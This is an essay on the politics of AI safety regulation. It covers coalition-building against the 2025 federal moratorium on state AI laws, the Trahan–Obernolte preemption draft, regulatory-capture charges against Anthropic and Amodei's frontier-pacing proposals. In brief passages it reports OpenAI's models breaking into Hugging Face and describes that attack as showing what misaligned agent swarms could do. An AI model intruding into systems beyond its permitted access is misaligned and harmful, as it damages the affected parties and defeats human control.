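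In *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (2007), Guus Velders and co-authors estimated the size of this benefit by comparing emissions under the treaty with scenarios in which production had kept growing. They calculated that by 2010 the treaty would be avoiding the equivalent of roughly 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments wrote to limit warming, aimed to cut about 2 billion tonnes a year in its first period, from 2008 to 2012. The United States never ratified Kyoto, though it had joined the Montreal Protocol. The ozone treaty's estimated annual benefit to the climate was thus five or six times Kyoto's target.

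The benefit was so large because CFCs damage both the ozone layer and the climate. Every tonne that factories didn't make helped both, whatever the negotiators had in mind. Compute is different because the same chips can train a dangerous model or run the safety research that would make it less dangerous, and a chip that exporters can't sell to China may go to an American developer instead.

Like the treaty, AI policy has the advantage that a few companies supply the crucial input. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and today Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC makes them. But the treaty came to cover every country, banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to switch, whereas chip controls single out rivals. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, and no country expected CFCs to give it a military advantage.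 Cheating was easier to detect too, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air but can't detect a secret training run that way. In 2019 they used such measurements to trace illegal CFC production to eastern China.

Even the Montreal Protocol shows that a rule can leave out a danger its negotiators were not thinking about. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments added limits on hydrofluorocarbons to the treaty, almost entirely to protect the climate. They could do so quickly because the treaty already had members, inspectors' data and a fund. Export licensing might one day be adapted for AI safety in the same way, if governments extended its records and chip tracking to domestic developers.

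The closest current match in AI is probably the protection of model weights. A company that guards its weights to keep trade secrets from competitors also keeps them from terrorists and hostile governments, because the same security measures work against all of them. As with CFCs, the benefit occurs even if no one cares about it.

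## What happens when safety advocates ally with people who have other aims?

In 2025, safety advocates helped defeat a federal ban on state AI laws, probably their most important win in Congress so far. Their allies included songwriters, children's groups and Republican governors, few of whom were thinking about catastrophic risk. A year later, according to critics, the same alliance led safety groups to reject a federal bill that contained much of what they wanted.

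### Bootleggers and Baptists

When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, he found that companies sometimes feared losing rules that were expensive to follow. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also want them because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

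Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that when moral advocates ally with groups that profit from a rule, the advocates care about the broad principle and the profiting groups care about the details. Bootleggers, for example, would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they "want to limit competition, not intake". Signs of such an alliance in a rule include exemptions for existing companies, stricter limits for new ones, and requirements to use a particular technology.

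His main example is a 1977 American law that made every new coal-fired power station install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, even if the station burned clean coal. The law delighted producers of dirty coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups. Miners of cleaner western coal lost much of their advantage.

The alliance over the northern spotted owl worked out better for the environment. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices rose, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned plenty of forest, reported quarterly earnings 81 percent higher than a year before. The reduction in logging that protected the owls also benefited Weyerhaeuser, whereas the eastern coal producers gained because the scrubber rule gave power stations less reason to buy clean coal.

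The R Street Institute applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that the advocates are mostly sincere, but expects the resulting rules to burden small companies most. The frontier safety laws passed so far don't fit this prediction well. California's SB 53, for example, puts most of its duties on the largest developers. A rule that kept newcomers out might reduce catastrophic risk slightly by limiting the number of companies with dangerous models. But the established developers are closest to building such models, and they have little reason to support a rule that restrains them.

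### Alliances that depend on a vague word

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a different kind of alliance, in which people agree on a claim but mean different things by it. Between 2008 and 2018 he asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) lists 17 different answers, including introspection, being awake, pleasure and pain, and sensing where one's limbs are. Most people were surprised to hear the other answers, but nearly all of them valued whatever they meant by the word, so they could easily agree that conscious beings matter.

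Critch calls this a conflationary alliance. It grows because people can attach different meanings to the word, which lets more of them join. Its members tend to resist a clear definition because that would split them into smaller groups. The interviews were informal and he reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence about consciousness, but the mechanism is plausible. He mentions "safety" as another word that might work this way but doesn't argue for it.

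There is some sign that allies use "AI safety" to mean different things. In *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025), the founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, praised the vote as right "for kids, for families, and for our future". A researcher worried about losing control of AI would also use the term "AI safety laws", but would have different laws in mind.

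The allies Yandle describes want the same rule and can be open about their different reasons, but those Critch describes use the same word and may not discover that they want different rules until someone starts drafting one. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, made a similar point in the institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, saying it was easy to agree "on what we don't want" and harder to say what people do want.

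### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Under the Senate's version, states that kept enforcing such laws would have lost access to a $42 billion broadband fund. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) cites a Stanford count of 131 AI laws passed by 43 states since 2016.

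Opponents of the moratorium had very different reasons. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors supported "American AI dominance" but objected to losing their states' powers. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, realised that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. The legislature would not meet again for two years. Unions feared automation without any protection for workers. Songwriters wanted to keep laws against AI imitations of their voices, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that the conservative activist Mike Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies.

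Safety groups did much of the organising. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, helped bring together more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators, and collected more than 25,000 petitions from voters. In public, safety groups mostly used their allies' arguments. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Encode, a youth-led group that also works on frontier safety, warned about deepfake pornography and scams against old people. As the title suggests, the coalition's members understood that their motives differed. But *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary by a writer who worries about extinction, observed that hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk.

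The alliance nearly broke on Sunday 29 June, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter. The moratorium would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would help advance her bill on children's online safety. The compromise would still have banned state laws that regulate AI models, as News From The States reported, so it gave safety advocates nothing.

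That night two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published an analysis of the new text, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). It pointed out that a law would be exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so its burden on AI is probably disproportionate. Cruz's side could have argued that the phrase applied only to the last item in the list of exempt laws, but the comma before it suggested that it applied to every item. So the amendment probably would not have protected the laws Blackburn cared about.

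Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Davis and the broadcaster Steve Bannon reportedly lobbied Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal that night and co-sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment early on 1 July by 99 votes to one.

The margin greatly exaggerates the strength of the opposition. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, who called the result "a really close win" and said Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite the party once the moratorium was lost. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. On Monday evening a reporter counted three likely Republican opponents, one short of the four needed to remove the clause if every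 Democrat voted to remove it.

Transformer concluded that the moratorium's defeat was more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, and thought a moratorium only on laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. This seems right, since Blackburn had accepted a deal that gave up those laws, then left it because it didn't protect the laws she cared about.

### What the vote saved

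No state had a frontier safety law in force in July 2025, so the vote mainly preserved the states' freedom to pass them. New York's legislature had approved the RAISE Act a few weeks earlier, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) had warned that both versions of the moratorium would curb such laws. California's SB 53 followed in September, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026. Encode sponsored the California law and helped pass New York's. Under the compromise, states that accepted the broadband money could not have enforced any of these laws until about 2030, though a rich state such as California might have refused the money.

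The direct benefit has been modest so far, because none of these laws is known to have stopped or delayed a frontier model. They may matter more as leverage in negotiations over federal law. If Congress wants to replace state laws, it has to offer something better than they provide, and each new state law raises the minimum it has to offer.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed after seeing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to LawAI. Congress received their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It included audits and reporting duties for large developers and protection for whistleblowers. In return, federal law would displace (preempt) state laws on the same subject for three years.

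The preemption was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. According to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), it covered only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI and did not affect laws on how AI is used. Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among the laws affected.

Prominent safety groups rejected the draft bill. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a policy commentator who liked the draft, calls the rejection a damaging mistake. He writes that ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. The link was weak because the bill left laws on the use of AI in place, though a state law on how companies design chatbots for children might count as regulating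 development and so be preempted.

Leicht traces the rejection partly to the 2025 alliance. Unions, child-safety groups and populists are very good at defeating bills together. But most of them would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about frontier models, so safety groups that depend on them can't easily accept such a trade either. He admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition on privacy, copyright or jobs, because that politician has now seen what happened to Trahan.

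The groups had substantial reasons of their own. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought the draft's federal rules offered too little to justify stopping states from passing their own protections (Your AI Reference, *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act proposing federal preemption*, 2026). Bullock, who had helped expose the flaw in the 2025 compromise, thought the draft was worth repairing but harmful as written.

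Some advocates also expected better offers later. Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that Obernolte's earlier proposal, which traded transparency rules for a moratorium, became untenable once Illinois passed a law requiring audits. Each further state law would strengthen the advocates' position. The June draft included audits, which fits this prediction, although its drafters may have planned them before Illinois acted.

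The case for keeping state powers grew stronger after June. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and California then planned much stricter rules on how companies develop AI. A three-year freeze could have blocked those rules.

By December the draft had become the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have left stronger state laws in place. The groups' refusal probably contributed to that. But the revised bill set no binding federal safety standards, and Congress had passed nothing. So the groups were right that they could get the preemption clause removed, but it is still unclear whether they can get a federal law passed.

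### What each ally wants, and what it might settle for

An ally that can get what it wants in a separate deal may leave at any time. The third column of the table is a judgement based on these groups' stated aims and on deals politicians have offered them.

| Ally | Wants | Might accept instead | Conflict with reducing catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China hawks | To keep advanced chips and models from China | Looser rules at home, so that American companies can go faster | Encourages racing and makes an agreement with China harder |
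| Unions | Protection from automation and a say in how employers use AI | Pay, retraining or job guarantees | Rules for workplaces don't reach a company's own research, and building workers gain from data centres |
| Child-safety groups | Limits on chatbots and social media, and the right to sue | Preemption that exempts laws protecting children | A company can protect children fully while it develops a dangerous model |
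| Artists | Consent and payment for the use of their work | Licences and royalties | Favours rich developers and gives them a reason to hide their training data |
| Data-centre opponents | Lower bills, less noise and local control | Companies that pay for their own power, or build elsewhere | Also leaves safety researchers short of compute |

In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her office, Sen. Marsha Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws "until" it had passed federal laws on children's safety and privacy. Child-safety groups opposed her compromise with Cruz, but mainly because its exemptions looked worthless. Nobody knows how many would still have opposed it if the exemptions had been sound.

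Musicians' demands are even easier to meet without making AI safer. According to The Trichordist, the American Federation of Musicians wants its members to have a say in whether companies train AI on their performances, and to be paid if companies do. A developer with enough money could agree to both demands and still build the same model.

China hawks and data-centre opponents resemble the timber company in Yandle's example more closely, because they want to restrict compute, which also limits dangerous AI. But China hawks want to restrict it only in China, and data-centre opponents only in their own county. If the chips go to an American developer or the data centre is built in the next state, these allies are satisfied even though the total amount of compute hardly changes.

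Some religious conservatives may be harder to satisfy with a side deal, such as money or an exemption, because they object to superhuman AI itself. Joe Allen, a writer who works with Bannon, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". Not all religious critics share this objection. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly".

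### Should there be a popular movement?

Safety advocates could also try to build their own mass movement, but few people have joined one so far. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In a 2025 poll that the article cites, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

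Supporters of a broad movement think it has to start from what people already fear. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, wants advocates to run "full speed ahead" towards parents and people who live near data centres. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that persuasion alone can never match the industry's money. He thinks safety advocates need allies with votes and members, and that if they stay out of politics, others will write the laws.

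Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a mass movement would be a poor way to pursue AI safety. Movements commit to simple demands and treat changes as betrayal, but the right demands on AI keep changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be useless. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because road deaths showed whether they were succeeding. Nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe in that way, so a movement would probably drift towards jobs, bias or general hostility to technology companies.

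He also feared for the credibility of existing support. He thought senators took the opposition in 2025 seriously because it looked spontaneous, and that they might have dismissed it if safety funders had organised the callers. He expected a movement's worst moments to hurt expert advocates too. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged in which he said the proper response to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

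The record so far partly supports both sides. The coalition of 2025 consisted mostly of groups that already had their own members and causes, which is close to what Leicht recommends. He praises Encode for pairing youth advocacy with work against child abuse material. He also feared that populists would drop extinction from the agenda, but not all of them have. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people who warn of extinction. The data-centre bill he introduced the next month cites the danger to humanity, though the meeting may not be the reason. The bill has little chance of passing, and Leicht's critics have not yet solved that problem.

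In *The Flood*, Leicht proposes several separate safety organisations with different allies. Any AI law will probably need 60 votes in the Senate, so it needs supporters who can defend it to conservatives, technology enthusiasts and the left. These organisations would sometimes fight each other, but he thinks that is better than relying on one coalition whose strategy might be wrong.

### Can a bad rule be worse than none?

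Barnett, who objected to copyright limits on training data, also argued more generally against helping other people pass their preferred rules. He wrote that people who oppose AI to protect jobs or art will design rules for those purposes, and those rules will target the dangerous parts of AI only by coincidence. Because a system of regulation can be very hard to replace once a government has built it, advocates who choose a poor rule because it is "better than nothing" may lose the chance of a good one. If there is time, he would prefer to ask openly for rules to prevent extinction, which is "quite a natural thing to care about".

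Yandle offers a reason to expect this kind of lock-in. Groups that fought hard to get a rule passed will defend it. He also describes what can weaken their influence, such as new technology that makes a protected business obsolete, as happened to AT&T's telephone monopoly. AI changes fast enough that many rules will become obsolete. Whether anyone repeals them depends on who still profits. A copyright licensing system would create a permanent group of people living on the payments, whereas perhaps only some lawyers earn an income from SB 53's incident reports. Presidential orders have hardly locked in at all, as the repeated changes to chip controls show.

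In the comments on Barnett's essay, scasper replied that Barnett had argued against adopting other people's agendas, which few advocates proposed, and not against working with them on particular measures. Another commenter thought general advice about whom to ally with was too abstract to guide any real decision. Barnett agreed that people should not refuse all collaboration and said he only wanted them to avoid rushing into it.

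The strongest reply is that there may be no time to get a better rule. In 2022 Barnett made an exception for the case where very powerful AI is less than five years away, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic makes that exception easier to invoke now. Short timelines make lock-in less important, because a bad rule has fewer years to do harm, and they weaken the case for waiting for a better federal bill. But they would also have made the preemption in the Trahan–Obernolte draft more harmful, since a three-year freeze might have covered the whole period in which state laws could help.

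### When these alliances have worked

The allies had their clearest success in July 2025, when they only had to vote to delete a clause and didn't have to agree on what should replace it. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* concludes from this that opponents of a bad bill can honestly use every argument against it, including ones they care little about, but people who want to pass a good bill need to explain what it is really for. The state safety laws fit this advice, since their texts name catastrophic risk and their sponsors defended them on that ground.

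The moratorium also threatened every member of the coalition at once, and the coalition was partly lucky that Cruz failed to win any of them over with concessions. If his drafters had written a sound exemption for children and musicians, Blackburn would probably have kept to the deal, and the states might have lost the power to regulate frontier models. The coalition needed lawyers who could read the text within hours, and allies whom Blackburn trusted to tell her that the exemption was flawed. Conservative activists and Tennessee musicians could reach her in a way that safety researchers could not.

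Allies who want to pass a rule need more closely matched aims. Their alliance reduces catastrophic risk if the ally gains from the same restriction that makes AI less dangerous, as the timber company gained from the protection of the owls. It also has to leave safety groups free to accept a good offer. ARI kept that freedom in 2025, when it objected to freezing state laws "without a serious replacement". If Leicht is right, most of ARI's allies would reject a freeze however good the replacement was.

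## Does suspicion about their motives weaken safety advocates?

People who ask for AI rules often stand to gain from them, and their opponents point this out. Experiments suggest that suspicion about a speaker's motives makes the speaker less persuasive. There is little sign that such suspicion has stopped a safety law, and nobody appears to have measured how it affects trust in safety groups.

### How people judge a speaker's motives

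Motive attribution is inferring, correctly or not, why someone supports a policy. People look at who gains, who pays for the campaign, and whether the speaker is arguing against their own interest. The psychologist Harold Kelley described one part of this process, discounting, in which people give less weight to one explanation for a behaviour when another is available. If a seat-belt manufacturer calls for a seat-belt law, people may give less weight to concern for drivers as the motive because profit could also explain the call.

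In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how a speaker's apparent self-interest affects persuasion. Participants read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more or less power. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken gave students a political candidate's speech against a company that was polluting a river. The speech changed more opinions when students were told that the candidate had business ties or was addressing business supporters. Students thought the candidate was less sincere when telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear.

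These participants knew little about the speaker, read one message and gave their opinions straight away. Voters hear from many sides, usually know a politician's party and can hear the accused person's reply. Still, the effect does appear in politics. When Adam Berinsky tested corrections to the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would set up "death panels", the one that worked best quoted a Republican, whose party gained from the rumour. In AI, it is harder to tell who is arguing against their own interest. A chief executive who warns about his own product seems to be doing so, but listeners can also take the warning as advertising or as a bid for rules that hurt competitors.

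It is rational to give a warning less weight when it serves the speaker's interests. Suppose a chief executive would call for regulation with probability p if AI were very dangerous and with probability q if it were not. Hearing the call should multiply a listener's odds that AI is very dangerous by p/q. Suppose also that p is 0.8 and the listener starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that AI is very dangerous. If regulation would hurt the company, q might be 0.1, and the listener's estimate should rise to 67 percent. If regulation would help the company, q might be 0.6, and the estimate should rise only to 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but as long as p is at least as large as q, even a self-interested call for regulation should not make the listener think AI is safer.

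People also tend to overestimate how much self-interest drives others. Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner (1998) asked students how many of their peers would give blood for free and how many would for $15. The students expected payment to nearly double the number, but the real difference was much smaller. So listeners may suspect advocates of selfishness more often than they should.

### The accusation against Anthropic in 2025

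In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the industry it should govern. Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state AI laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Two weeks earlier, California's Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, an AI law that Anthropic supported.

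Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups are among the company's most important customers and that SB 53 exempts smaller companies. His reply answers the charge about start-ups but doesn't rule out a gain over large competitors. Anthropic already had a safety framework, so the law required little new work from it and made slower rivals catch up. But a sincere safety advocate would also want those rivals to catch up, so Anthropic's support for the law can't show which motive mattered more.

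Sacks has interests too. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest.

### What research on capture has found

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues study how AI companies influence American policy. They define capture as industry influence producing a policy that harms the public interest. Under this definition, successful lobbying for a good law is not capture.

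In early 2024, researchers interviewed 17 policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts in 15 interviews described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and information management in nine. Most experts feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hurt competitors, and one of those thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

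This is some evidence against Sacks's theory, but it is limited and getting old. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and the experts may be wrong about lobbying. One expert dismissed the competition theory because AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, which is no longer true of Anthropic. Another thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law and force competitors to match them, which fits SB 53 well. Wei and colleagues also note that companies sometimes make accusations of capture that seem self-serving.

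In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down risks, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 percent of the articles, and that it is red tape, in 15 percent.

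The counts depend heavily on judgement and on the choice of articles. Two people labelled each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected but in 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Birhane and colleagues also count companies breaking privacy or copyright law as capture, while under Wei and colleagues' definition such a breach would count only if it led to a bad policy. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what effects it has.

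Both studies suggest that AI companies mostly use their influence to weaken regulation. A company that asks for strict rules is therefore unusual, but that doesn't clear it of suspicion.

### Safety as a way to avoid regulation

Other critics say companies talk about safety to escape rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish two ways a company can use a protective technology to do this. It can get around an existing law, for example by encrypting personal data and arguing that privacy law no longer covers it. It can also influence future law. When companies present safety tests as a young science that they understand best, legislators may settle for voluntary commitments. In 2024, for example, Amodei cited the immaturity of AI evaluations as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively.

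A safety test can find real dangers and also help a company put off regulation. Yew and Judge don't claim that the technologies protect no one. SB 53 partly supports their worry, because it lets each company write the standard it must meet. Their criticism applies less to Amodei's later proposals, which would make safety tests compulsory.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit their pace, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026)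 reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

The next day Sacks told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they should agree among themselves not to build it, without asking for anything in return (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they could form a cartel, and an approval process to replace product liability. He also told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

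Amodei (2026) published the second version, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He asks Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The table compares the main proposals with what Anthropic already does.

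| Proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments and independent audits | Publishes risk reports and lets METR review parts of them |
| Evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
| Government power to block training or release | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

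A legal mandate would not need the antitrust exemption that Sacks objected to, but it would still involve government approval, and he called the new plan "regulatory capture" as well. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that run many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Other industry leaders spoke up at about the same time, but mostly for their own ideas. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation". In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception"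 outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals.

### Would the plan help Anthropic?

Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, and one with $50 million would spend 20 percent. Whether that matters depends on which companies the law covers. SB 53 applies its full set of duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the smallest of them would pay about 2 percent. Amodei's plan is for frontier developers, so a business adapting a small model would probably be exempt from most of it. That would answer Sacks's objection, but it would also leave out some small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

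A more serious suspicion is that the plan would preserve Anthropic's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that the company was winning and preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Investors did not seem alarmed by the November plan. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading on 19 November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have expected Congress to do nothing.

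Some of the plan's terms would clearly hurt Anthropic. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one federal law that displaced state laws and protected anyone who complied from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. Amodei says federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and a company that obeyed it could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already opposed displacing state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the policy's proposed framework.

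The speed limit could also hurt the leader most. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the law worked the same way, a company that was behind could use its latest model for research immediately, while the leader would have to wait two or three months. The delay would hurt Anthropic especially, because METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in the progress of Anthropic's models to AI's help with research.

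Anthropic has voluntarily given up much less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the company's 14-day wait absurdly short. If AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, as he supposes, the waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's waiting period could grow.

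Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true only in some cases. The plan would probably restrain Anthropic along with everyone else and leave it in a strong position. If the leading company proposed a rule that would ruin it, that would be better evidence of its sincerity, but it would be much less likely to propose such a rule.

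### Who pays for the safety groups?

Most safety groups sell nothing, so their critics look at their donors. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics saw the same circle of people funding the advice, the research and the company that might benefit. Moskovitz has reportedly moved much of his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, so he would not profit personally from those shares, though his connection to the company remains.

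The connection is real, but it doesn't prove that donors buy opinions. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study described a subtler problem, in which companies support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. The same could happen with philanthropy, where a donor's money can make one view much more prominent than others even if everyone the donor funds is sincere.

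Some accusations about funding have rested on weaker evidence. In 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent legal demands to several critics it suspected him of backing, including Encode. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports. But METR said publicly that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating, and it did so shortly before the company sold shares to the public, when an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had good reason to keep quiet.

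Supporters of weaker rules have wealthy donors too. Brockman, who in November signed OpenAI's call for limits, had earlier helped fund a political group that campaigns for industry-friendly policies. By the logic of the persuasion experiments, that funding could make his call more convincing, because he is arguing against his known position, or less convincing, if people conclude he doesn't mean it.

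### Public opinion on the reasons for AI rules

Some critics suspect that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

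This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction theory. The participants read a few headlines once, though, and the experiments measured only worry. People can worry about many things at once, but a legislature has limited time. A committee could spend its year on bioweapons and never get to hiring algorithms, even if voters cared about both. The experiments also didn't test what Wei and colleagues' experts were mostly concerned about, which was companies steering officials.

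There is less evidence on whether the reason given for an AI rule changes support for it. Polls on California's SB 1047 in 2024 show how much wording can matter. A YouGov poll for a group that supported the bill found 78 percent in favour. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent in favour among voters who had been told that the bill could bring huge fines for start-ups and drive jobs away. But the polls differed in how they described both the bill's effects and its purpose, so they can't isolate the effect of a stated motive.

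Climate policy offers a cleaner test. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) gave Americans different reasons for cutting emissions, such as economic or health benefits, and found that these did little to raise support compared with the usual argument about climate risks. If AI is similar, advocates gain little by changing the reason they give. They may not need to, because 80 percent of American adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down.

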